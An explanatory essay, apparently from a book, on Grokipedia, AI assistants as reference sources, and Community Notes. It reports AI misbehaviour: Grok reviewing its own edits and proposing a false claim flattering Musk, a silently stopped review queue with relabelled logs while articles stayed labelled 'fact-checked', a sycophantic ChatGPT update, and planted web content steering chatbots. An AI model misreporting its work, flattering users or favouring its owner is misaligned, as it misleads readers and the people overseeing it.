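Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written by Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI. It opened on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles, by PolitiFact's count. The European Digital Media Observatory reports that it had more than six million by mid-January 2026. Wikipedia's volunteers took nineteen years to write that many in English. xAI pays all the site's costs, so it needs no subscribers or donors. At launch, its home page was little more than a search box.

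### A million articles to correct

Musk had accused Wikipedia of left-wing bias for several years. In September 2025, he said that Grok would take a source such as a Wikipedia page, identify what was true, half true, false or missing, and rewrite the page accordingly (Fortune, 2025). The day after Grokipedia launched, he promised it would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy", which in breadth alone would mean billions of articles.

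A few days later he said on a podcast that his team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify and delete". Wikipedia's licence permits this as long as the copy credits the original and carries the same licence. PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's articles were often copied almost entirely from Wikipedia.

Estimates of how much Grok kept from Wikipedia differ. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* reports that more than half of the entries were largely kept. Saeedeh Mohammadi and Taha Yasseri compared the most heavily edited articles and found that only about a third closely resembled the Wikipedia versions. Both estimates can be right if Grok rewrote contested subjects more freely than others, which fits Indicator's finding that the sensitive entries were the ones with new text and poorer sources.

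### Three minutes to a decision

Readers cannot edit Grokipedia articles, but those with an account can propose a change by highlighting a passage and filling in a form. Proposals join a queue marked "in review", where Grok approves or rejects them and makes the changes it approves. Each article has a public log of the proposals and their outcomes. Grok also submits its own proposals, under the names "grok" and "Grok Editor", and approves or rejects those too.

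The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University collected Grokipedia's edits from a live public feed between October 2025 and January 2026. Half of all suggestions got a decision within about three minutes. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok's own suggestions jumped in December and came to make up more than three-quarters of the total. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 per cent of readers'. It rejected, for example, its own proposal to record that the Democratic politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had refused an interview with a Fox News host, on the grounds that this was a minor personal conflict.

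Grok rejects a third of its own suggestions, so there is some review. But the reviewer has the same training as the author, so a mistake that seemed reasonable when Grok proposed it will often seem reasonable when Grok reviews it. Wikipedia's editors at least have different blind spots from one another. On 31 January 2026, the day after the US government released more files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him, although the new batch mentioned him several times.

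### Five months without a change

In the summer of 2026, two American researchers who study online influence noticed that some suggested edits to Grokipedia had been in review for more than six weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they suggested an uncontroversial, easily checked edit stating that Musk's rocket company SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. That suggestion stayed in the queue too, along with identical ones from other readers (DiResta and Robertson, 2026, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*).

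Grokipedia publishes no ranking of its pages, so they built a sample using its search box, which lists the most-viewed titles containing whatever word a visitor types. They entered the 10,000 most common words in Grokipedia's titles and collected more than 300,000 pages. The analysis covers 34,519 pages that had at least one suggested edit, with 225,496 suggestions in total.

No decision in the sample is dated later than about 24 April. On the article about ChatGPT, Grok approved 12 suggestions submitted that day and ruled on none submitted afterwards. Across the sample, 13,002 suggestions were still in review. Readers were by then sending in only about 216 a week, which would account for less than a third of the backlog, so part of it had probably built up before the halt. Spam does not explain the backlog, since about 97 per cent of all suggestions were labelled as factual updates, and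 until April the system had approved 76.5 per cent of those.

Grok could in principle have kept revising articles invisibly while the queue was stalled. To test this, DiResta and Robertson compared about 480 pages that the Internet Archive had saved both before and after 24 April. The text had not changed on any of them.

The log had also changed. On 14 March Grok seems to have rewritten the encyclopedia wholesale. Each suggestion in the log refers to a highlighted passage. Where the rewrite removed that passage, the software relabelled the suggestion as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found". The Tow Center's copy shows ten approved edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales. The live site now lists nine of them as rejected, although the article seems to include the requested changes. Because of this relabelling, the true approval rate before April was probably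 higher than 76.5 per cent. The live feed had disappeared by early March, so without the Tow Center's copy nobody outside xAI could have shown that the record was wrong.

Most people who suggested edits did so once, but 13 people had sent in 42.6 per cent of all the readers' suggestions, nearly 40,000 of them, and one had proposed more than 8,000 corrections to 4,000 pages. They maintained the encyclopedia unpaid, much as Wikipedia's editors do, but had no one to complain to when their work stopped having any effect. One of them wrote in June that someone he took to be on the xAI team had acknowledged the problem and could tell him nothing more. The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating* adds that xAI did not reply to questions from The Verge. Volunteers on the Spanish Wikipedia had been able to leave and take the articles with them, whereas Grokipedia's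 contributors could copy much of its text but not the model that wrote it.

Labour costs cannot have caused the halt, since one part-time editor could have read 216 suggestions a week. xAI has given no reason. It may have wanted the computing power elsewhere, been planning a new version, or lost interest. Musk had not posted about the site since February. Otlet's catalogue slowed similarly when its founders turned to congresses and museums, though his staff still had cards to cut and paste and would have noticed if the work had stopped. Grokipedia's articles kept their "fact-checked by Grok" label, and a reader who did not look closely at the dates had no reason to think anything was wrong.

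The updates resumed in late September. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) describes Grok rechecking some articles and working through readers' suggestions again. Монахова's *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* reports that Grok had already checked several pages, including those on Barack Obama and Musk. Version 0.3 followed within days, with a new logo and redesigned home and live-edits pages, according to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026). When Adair looked at the site about a month later, many articles were still out of date, and the home page seemed always to feature the one about Musk.

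### What it cites

Grokipedia has no public list of trusted sources like the one Wikipedia's editors keep. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared the launch version with Wikipedia and concluded that most of Wikipedia's limits on sources were gone. Grokipedia cited more publications that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable. It also cited some conversations with the Grok chatbot, using the model's own earlier output as evidence.

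Indicator, which Mantzarlis co-founded, counted 34 citations of InfoWars, the conspiracy website of Alex Jones. Other coverage of the same research reported 42 citations of Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum. These numbers are tiny for so large a work, and not all of the citations are faults. One InfoWars citation supports the statement that InfoWars published lists of supposed victims of the Clintons, which a strict editor might allow. The sources Grokipedia relies on in ordinary articles matter more.

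*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compares the sources cited in 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-revised articles with those cited in their Grokipedia counterparts, using articles collected in September 2026. An AI model sorted nearly 600,000 citations into eight types of source. A second model's labels matched the first's on 81.8 per cent of a sample of 400, and two people then checked half of that sample. News reporting made up 43.5 per cent of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9 per cent of Grokipedia's, while scholarly work made up about 27 per cent and 10 per cent respectively. The share of citations to posts, personal blogs and other user-generated material was nearly five times as large in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia, and the share to think tanks and campaigning organisations was 2.7 times as large.

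The gap was widest in articles on history and society, where 14 per cent of Grokipedia's citations were scholarly, against 36 per cent of Wikipedia's. The two encyclopedias' articles on the Holocaust, the American Revolutionary War and Ayn Rand were among the least similar in their sources, while those on Switzerland and San Francisco were nearly identical. The source categories don't measure quality, and a census table may be a better source than a newspaper. Still, it is hard to see why citing fewer historians would improve an article on the Holocaust.

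Grokipedia's articles were also longer and had fewer citations per thousand words, 21.8 against Wikipedia's 34.0. Triedman and Mantzarlis found more citations in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, but they looked at the whole launch version, in which Wikipedia's many short, thinly sourced articles count as much as its best ones. The number of citations in Grokipedia rises almost in proportion to article length, at about 21 per thousand words, while Wikipedia's varies widely from article to article. The model seems to cite at a steady rate and not to cite more where a claim is disputed, though the study did not test this.

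### Slant and error

Across many articles, the political difference between Grokipedia and Wikipedia is smaller than the publicity suggests. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) is the largest audit so far, covering 1,394 article pairs. It describes earlier work that found mostly left-leaning framing in both encyclopedias, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. Mohammadi and Yasseri found that Grok's rewritten articles on religion, history, and literature and art cited news outlets further to the right.

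An average can hide a much stronger slant in individual articles, however, because it mixes contested pages with thousands that Grok barely changed. For example, NBC News reported in the weeks after the launch that the article on Hitler first mentioned the Holocaust after about 13,000 words. Wikipedia's mentions it in the first paragraph.

Factual errors are easier to count, at least for someone who knows the subject. Adair counted 32 in Grokipedia's article on his career in journalism, which runs to 5,600 words and explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. Wikipedia's article on him has 700 words and no errors. Length explains only part of the difference, since 700 words would contain four errors at Grokipedia's rate. Grok seemed to have made up only seven of the 32 details, such as an award from Manhattan College. A second Grokipedia article confused him with a baseball coach of the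 same name, who died in 2002, and described one man who had managed the Chicago White Sox and won a Pulitzer Prize.

This is one man's entry, but others report similar mistakes. Harrison's *Nine Based Takes on Grokipedia* says that the site favours first-person sources such as LinkedIn, and that its entry on Steven Pruitt, English Wikipedia's most prolific editor, still listed a job he had left. PolitiFact found that Grok had copied the article on the singer Feist from Wikipedia and added that her father died in May 2021, citing a 2017 article. In *Grokipedia*, his first look at the site, Sanger traced several errors to bad sources that the model lacked the judgement to question.

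### What its critics would keep

Several of these critics think an AI-written encyclopedia could be good. DiResta said on a Lawfare podcast that her own entry was "two-thirds fantastic and one-third insane". She and Robertson found many thorough, well-organised articles, and expect that a version with people properly involved could cover notable people and events more widely than volunteers can. Adair credits Grok with finding details in obscure parts of the internet. His entry also had a section on criticism of his work, which his Wikipedia entry lacks.

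A working Grokipedia could also record an election result in every affected article within minutes, and it can write about a minor politician or a second-division football club without waiting for somebody to take an interest. Wikipedia rejected a draft on Donna Strickland months before she won the Nobel Prize, and a model with looser rules would probably have published one. This helps only with subjects documented online. Grok has no text to draw on about a people who pass on their history by word of mouth, and where sources are thin it is more likely to confuse two people with the same name. Millions of Grokipedia's minor pages have had no visits, so no reader has been there to notice such errors.

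Quillette's *AI and the Wiki Wars*, published on 11 April 2026, thirteen days before Grokipedia stopped changing, called Grokipedia a threat for which Wikipedia's "knowledge monopoly" was unprepared. There is better evidence that competition has been good for Wikipedia. Leung and Strumpf, as summarised by Mehdizadeh and colleagues, followed 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies and found that those with a Grokipedia counterpart afterwards got more views and more human edits. Editing increased more where the two articles differed more. xAI did not choose its subjects at random, which may explain some of these increases, but it is plausible that editors see what they left out when they read a rival account.

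Sanger suggests that the model could improve its work by listing the points on which its sources conflict and asking people who know the subject about them in automated interviews. Volunteers would then help with the part the model does worst, but they would need some assurance that their answers would still be in the encyclopedia a month later.

### The model's faults and the owner's

Some of Grokipedia's faults would appear whoever owned it. Any current language model can confuse people who share a name, repeat itself, or cite a source that does not support the claim. Wiki Education's students had trouble with such citations. A charity running Grok with the same instructions would have produced much the same article about Adair.

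Other faults come from xAI's decisions or neglect, and could have occurred without AI. The company dropped Wikipedia's limits on sources. It labeled unchecked text "fact-checked", whereas LLMpedia's machine-written entries carry a warning. It also stopped the reviews without saying so and left a false record of past decisions. The Soviet publisher, by contrast, wrote to subscribers when it replaced its pages on Beria.

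The cause of the political slant is harder to identify. It may come from Grok's training text, the sources it now reads, or its instructions. Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that the site is "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project", but CJR also notes that outsiders don't know how much Musk can affect its decisions. Harrison finds Musk's own entry flattering, but a model trained partly on his admirers' posts might have written it that way without being told to. If xAI published Grok's instructions and kept a reliable log of its changes, outsiders could test these explanations against each other.

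The faction that took over the Croatian Wikipedia left evidence in the page histories, and other volunteers eventually had the votes to remove the group. Elon Musk, the man whose opinions are in question with Grokipedia, didn't need to take it over because he owned it from the start. He also owns Grok, the model that writes it, and X, the social network where Grok finds many of the day's topics.

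### How its text reaches other systems

Grokipedia has far fewer visitors than Wikipedia. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated 6.7 million visits in June 2026, which placed it 11,022nd among the world's websites. Grokipedia's counter shows 83 million views for the Obama article alone since the launch. Automated programs probably account for many of those views, because the two figures are hard to reconcile if both describe human readers.

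AI companies run some of those programs. When an assistant searches the web for an obscure subject, a long, tidy Grokipedia article may be among the few pages it finds. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by Ahrefs, a company that tracks search results, which found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, compared with about 25 million of Wikipedia. Most of the Grokipedia citations were in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Grokipedia's text can also enter a model's training data, which leaves no citation to count.

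Each step loses some provenance. Grok may copy a sentence from Wikipedia, alter it and attach a new source, and an assistant may then repeat the altered sentence with a link to Grokipedia. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia and the risks of invented knowledge* reports Yasseri's warning that in such answers "fluency is easily mistaken for reliability". Wikipedia's editors have ruled out Grokipedia as a source, which stops the error from returning to Wikipedia through an open citation, but the rule does not bind assistant makers. From April to September 2026, a person with a false statement in their Grokipedia biography could not get it corrected there, and ChatGPT might still have repeated it.

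## AI assistants as a general reference work

Few people visit Grokipedia, but many now ask AI assistants questions they might once have looked up in an encyclopedia. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and outside work they use it mostly for "asking", meaning seeking information or clarification. An earlier study by OpenAI and Harvard researchers, summarised in Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, classed 24 per cent of messages on consumer accounts as information-seeking in mid-2025, up from 14 per cent a year before. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* quotes the researchers' view that this use "appears to be a very close substitute for web search". At 2.5 billion messages a day, it came to about 600 million requests for information a day, compared with about five at Otlet's office in Brussels.

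### Who asks

Surveys show that more Americans come across AI answers in search results than seek them from chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February, found that about half used chatbots and a quarter used one daily. About four in ten used chatbots to search for information and 13 per cent to get news, while six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results. In December, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) put the share who see such summaries at least sometimes at 77 per cent.

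News is a smaller use of AI assistants. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on surveys in several dozen countries, found that 10 per cent of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent in 2025. Weekly use was 17 per cent in the youngest age group, but only 1 per cent of all respondents called AI their main source. Press Gazette notes that the share using chatbots for news was not rising in Britain or the United States, although *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reported in December that the American figure had risen since 2025. Search engines remain far ahead. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) found that seven in ten American adults get news from them at least sometimes.

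A third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable, a judgement that Wikipedia's editors make in public discussions. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44 per cent of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of non-users.

Nobody designed AI assistants as a universal knowledge scheme. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview", to learn how people would use it and where it would fail. Google added AI summaries to its existing search engine. Neither company began by deciding which subjects to cover or who should edit them. Subscribers, investors and advertisers fund these products, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that Google's own advertisements still appear on pages with a summary, sometimes above it. The developer holds authority by default, because it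 chooses the training text, writes the model's instructions, and runs the search system or pays another company to run it.

### A library, a market or a mind

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), political scientist Henry Farrell, psychologist Alison Gopnik, statistician Cosma Shalizi and sociologist James Evans compare large models with writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. They think it a mistake to picture a large model as an intelligent agent. The technologies they compare it with all let people use information that others have gathered, and some compress it. For example, a manufacturer who sees the price of tin rise can use less without knowing that a mine has closed. Prices, election results and national income figures all leave out detail, but people can act on them.

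On this account, a model compresses an enormous body of human writing and lets people rework it. Someone who asks an assistant for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters are in the training text. The comparison also suggests that AI will cause problems that require new safeguards. Print spread falsehoods as well as learning, and central banks that watched only a few figures missed the trouble in the housing market before 2008. Societies responded with editors, peer review, libel law and deposit insurance, all of which took long effort to establish.

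The opposing view is that models are becoming agents that know things. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* assumes this in its title. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defended the view at length in 2025. They argued that systems like ChatGPT answer questions, follow arguments and carry out plans, and that the best explanation is the ordinary one, that these systems have beliefs and goals.

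In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found that they could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal numbers, and that when they altered those numbers, the model predicted moves that fit the altered board. Although the model was trained only to predict the next move, it had also come to represent the board.

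Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models only track which words tend to follow which and do not represent the world at all. The Othello result counts against a claim that strong, though a board game is much simpler than the real world. Farrell and colleagues are more careful, but they wrote in March 2025 that AI systems were very far from the human ability to build new models of the world and revise them. AI systems have since proved new mathematical results, which a summary of existing writing would not contain.

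Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that a model can pass on reliable information, much as a thermometer does, without grasping why it is true. Some philosophers count reliably true belief as knowledge, but Hila reserves the word for people who can also give reasons for what they believe. Hila worries that users who get correct answers easily will stop learning those reasons. This matters, Hila argues, because a society needs people who know them.

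For someone who wants to look up a fact, much of this dispute matters less than whether the assistant gets the answer right and whether anybody can tell when it is wrong.

### How often they are right

The largest test of assistants on news was run by public broadcasters, which have a stake in the result. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Audiences had asked these questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", and the broadcasters added a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact. The journalists did not know which assistant had produced each answer, according to DW (2025), a German broadcaster that took part.

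*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the assistants' answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 per cent, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent. Gemini did worst by far because 72 per cent of its answers had a significant sourcing problem. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope more than a month after he died, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

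The headline figure is easy to misread, since four in five answers had no significant accuracy problem. Nobody rated newspaper articles or ordinary search results by the same criteria, so the study does not show whether people would have done better elsewhere. Broadcasters also compete with assistants for audiences, and the EBU (2025) was pressing regulators to act. Still, the complaint about sourcing is serious because readers need sources to catch the other errors.

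The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier, which can be roughly compared with its own answers in the later one. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent, the share with an accuracy problem from 31 to 25 per cent, and the share that confused fact with opinion from 12 to 3 per cent. The results improved even though the first test used paid versions of three of the four assistants and the second used free ones.

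Newer models do even better on narrow factual questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. The questions were based on same-day BBC reporting in six languages. The four best models answered more than 90 per cent correctly, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6 per cent. On a comparable English test, the best systems scored about 60 per cent in 2022 and a little over 80 per cent in 2024.

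Three further results from the same study make those scores less reassuring:

- **Open questions.** On one day the researchers removed the answer options, as in ordinary use, and average accuracy fell from 87 to about 70 per cent.
- **False assumptions.** When a question contained a subtly wrong detail, accuracy fell to between 19 and 70 per cent, depending on the model. The weakest accepted the invented fact 64 per cent of the time.
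- **Hindi.** Accuracy was 79 per cent, against 89 to 91 per cent in the other languages, and every model did worst there.

The test also had a weakness, because Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the questions and came first. All six models are now out of date, so current assistants probably do better. Assistants have long had trouble with false assumptions in questions, and people who look something up often have a detail wrong. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that Perplexity and another AI search engine once confidently described "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which does not exist.

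Most of the mistakes came from searching rather than reasoning. In 71.5 per cent of the errors, the model either found nothing useful or found a source with different details. Without web search, the models got 51 to 61 per cent of the questions right. For recent events, then, an assistant works much as the library comparison suggests, because it depends on what journalists have published and whether its search can find it.

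Google's summaries have similar strengths and faults. In the spring of 2026, Xu and colleagues submitted 55,393 popular searches and checked 98,020 claims from the resulting summaries against the pages they cited. The cited sites scored as more credible than the ordinary results beside them, but summaries with better sources were not more faithful to them. The cited page conflicted with 4.1 per cent of the claims and, as retrieved, did not address another 7 per cent.

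### The same mistake for everyone

A mistake in a widely used AI model can reach everyone who asks, whereas a newspaper's mistake reaches only its own readers, who may find the story reported correctly in another paper. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users, and the new version flattered people and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A central system also lets a single correction reach everyone, but this one depended on users noticing the fault, and a wrong date in an answer about medieval Hungary would not attract the same attention.

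Asking a second assistant helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two assistants each get one answer in ten wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one question in a hundred, and even then their answers may differ. If they were trained on the same faulty text, or their searches return the same page, both can be wrong on as many as one question in ten, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

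In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models on standard multiple-choice tests. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, well above chance. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Suzgun and colleagues found the same thing with news. One question was based on a BBC Hindi article reporting that Indians make up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, but models relied on English-language sources, which put the figure at 10 to 12 per cent. The products of all four companies made similar substitutions. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for questions in Hindi.

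Wikipedia's article on the Haymarket trial misled its readers, but Messer-Kruse could see the incorrect sentence and contest it. An AI assistant can also give many people the same mistake, but it words each answer slightly differently, so users may not realise that others have received it too.

### The same opinion for everyone

An assistant could narrow people's views without making any errors. Farrell and colleagues point out that a model is more accurate about what appears often in its training text than about what is rare. It will tend to give a competent version of the usual answer. This concern resembles the sociologist Max Weber's fear that bureaucracy would make societies uniform.

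Most of the direct experiments concern writing. In a 2024 study, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the assisted stories as better, especially those by less creative writers, but the assisted stories were also more similar to each other.

In a 2025 experiment, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha had 118 Indians and Americans write about subjects such as food and festivals, some with automatic suggestions from a language model. The suggestions pushed the Indians' writing towards American styles. For example, the model suggested pizza as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite festival.

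AI assistants can also shift people's opinions. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write on whether social media is good for society, and secretly set the assistant that some of them used to favour one side. People who wrote with it argued that side more often, and a survey afterwards found that their own views had moved the same way. Suzgun and colleagues cite an experiment in which methods that made AI systems more persuasive in political conversation also made them less accurate.

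Some loss of variety in people's beliefs is welcome, because beliefs also become more alike when people give up false ones. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4. Their confidence in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Wells would have welcomed this result. But both experiments relied on a model's ability to persuade, and they differed mainly in what the researchers had told the model to do.

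There is little evidence for lasting uniformity, because these experiments were short and mostly gave all participants the same model. In real use there are several assistants, and they draw on noticeably different sources. Farrell and colleagues suggest that developers could build models with different perspectives and have them debate. Developers have little commercial incentive to do this, because most people who ask a question want one answer.

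### Governments, owners and propagandists

A single answer that reaches millions of people is worth controlling, and China's government has gone furthest in doing so. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that would subvert state power, harm the country's image or undermine national unity. Services able to influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment. The measures' stated purpose is to promote the technology's healthy development while protecting national security, the public interest and citizens' rights.

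A technical standard of February 2024 set numerical requirements for these duties. Providers must keep a list of at least 500 questions that their model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is tested on. A second list covers matters such as China's political system, history and heroes. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these questions, so one that refused to discuss politics at all would fail. When the Chinese company DeepSeek's assistant became popular abroad in January 2025, users found that it would not discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Users can at least see from an open refusal that something is missing, but they can't see this from a fluent official account, just as readers couldn't see it from the altered poems in the *Siku Quanshu*.

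But DeepSeek had published its model's parameters, so others could change it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version it had retrained to answer the forbidden questions. People inside China still depend on services their government approves.

The American government has used its buying power instead. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful about facts and ideologically neutral. The order's stated reason is that ideological aims can make AI less accurate. Its main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the American founders. Google had paused that feature in 2024 and admitted it had gone wrong.

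The order covers only purchases and expresses hesitation about regulating models that companies sell privately. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing their models' instructions. But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological "dogma" and gives none from the other side, so a cautious vendor can guess which answers are likely to cause trouble. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid maintaining separate models for the government and the public. They could therefore make cuts that affect the public without being ordered to, as Le Breton did.

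Owners can act faster than governments. xAI's changes to Grok are the best documented because users extracted its instructions or the company later published them:

- **February 2025.** Users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company removed it.
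- **May 2025.** Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change, and began to publish Grok's instructions.
- **July 2025.** New instructions told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Within days it was praising Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed outdated code that had made Grok echo extremist posts by users of X.

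That July Musk also apologised for an answer in which Grok had named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. *The New York Times* reported that after he promised a fix, Grok named low birth rates instead. An encyclopedia could not verify either answer, so the change is a clearer sign of the owner's influence than a corrected date would be. Around the same time, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, had searched for its maker's views, and the company changed the model's instructions. If this explanation is right, an owner can influence an assistant without intending to.

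Other companies' choices are less visible. Xu and colleagues found that Google shows AI summaries much less often for politically sensitive searches. Google says it withholds them when a subject is sensitive or changing quickly, but it does not publish its criteria. This caution may be sensible, but outsiders cannot check whether Google applies it evenly.

Outsiders can also try to influence assistants through the web pages the assistants draw on. A network of little-visited sites known as Pravda republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. Its operators have not explained their purpose, but John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, said in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, then tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread, and reported that the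 chatbots repeated them 33 per cent of the time.

A later study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* found much lower rates. Four chatbots repeated disinformation in about 5 per cent of 416 answers and cited the network's sites in 8 per cent, often with a warning. The results differ partly because some of NewsGuard's questions assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it. The later study concluded that the network's pages appear mainly when a question is so obscure that few better pages exist. If so, more reporting on neglected subjects would help at least as much as blocking the sites.

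Developers have answered the charge of bias with published rules and tests. OpenAI's public Model Spec instructs its models not to pursue an agenda of their own and to present the main perspectives on contested questions objectively. In October 2025 the company estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. A month later Anthropic published a test that compares the quality of a model's replies to the same request made from opposite political sides, such as essays for and against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95 per cent for even-handedness, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

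These rules give outsiders something definite to hold a company to, and Anthropic released its test so that others could run it. But in both cases an AI model did the grading, and each company wrote the standard for its own test. Grok scored high a few months after the events of July, which also shows how little such a test can reveal about changes an owner might make later. An even-handed model can still be inaccurate, since it could argue both sides of a question equally well and get the facts wrong in both. A user who thinks an assistant has misjudged the evidence has no talk page on which to dispute it and can complain only to the company that made it.

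## Community Notes and AI mediators: systems that look for agreement

Readers of the social network X, unlike users of an AI assistant, can attach a correction where everyone can see it. Through Community Notes, volunteers write short notes under posts they think misleading, usually with a link to a source, and rate one another's notes. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, a method that researchers call bridging. This agreement replaces the authority that Wells wanted to give his editorial boards, and no editor rules on whether the note is true.

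Twitter, which became X in 2023, started Community Notes in January 2021 as a small American pilot called Birdwatch. Birdwatch at first counted votes, and a note needed 84 per cent of its raters to find it helpful. Researchers warned that an organised group could exploit such a rule. Twitter replaced the count with a formula, and in November 2022, shortly after Musk bought the company, it renamed the scheme and began showing successful notes under posts. By the end of 2024 nearly a million people had written or rated at least one note.

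### How the formula works

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the formula. It predicts the rating that one person will give one note, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

predicted rating = constant + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

- The constant reflects how generous raters are in general.
- The rater term is higher for a person who finds most notes helpful.
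- The note term measures how helpful people find the note beyond what their generosity and viewpoints would explain. X uses it to decide whether to show the note.
- The viewpoint scores can be positive or negative. Their product raises the prediction when rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

The program has no data on anyone's politics. It chooses all these numbers together so that its predictions come as close as possible to the real ratings, and people who usually rate notes alike end up with similar viewpoint scores. In practice the scores line up closely with left and right. The program also penalizes numbers that are far from zero, and the penalty is five times as heavy on the note term as on the viewpoint scores. It therefore explains as much support as it can by viewpoint, and a note gets a high term of its own only if people with different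 viewpoints like it.

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that the constant is 0.20, that all raters are equally generous, and that right-leaning raters have a viewpoint score of +1 and left-leaning raters −1. A hundred people rate each of two notes:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 72 of 80 | 35 of 50 |
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 2 of 20 | 33 of 50 |
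| All raters who found it helpful | 74 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
| Note's viewpoint score | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Note term | 0.30 | 0.48 |

Note A's average rating is 0.90 on the right and 0.10 on the left. Solving 0.20 + note term + viewpoint = 0.90 and 0.20 + note term − viewpoint = 0.10 gives a note term of 0.30 and a viewpoint of 0.40. The same calculation gives Note B a note term of 0.48 and a viewpoint of 0.02. The threshold for the note term is 0.40, so X would show Note B and not Note A, although Note A received more votes.

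This leaves out the penalties, which matter a lot for notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026, *Needs More Ratings*) calculates that the penalty on the note term has the effect of about nine extra ratings pulling every note towards zero. With 100 ratings, Note B's term drops from 0.48 to 0.44 and the note still passes. With 20 ratings in the same proportions, the term would drop to 0.33 and X would wait for more ratings.

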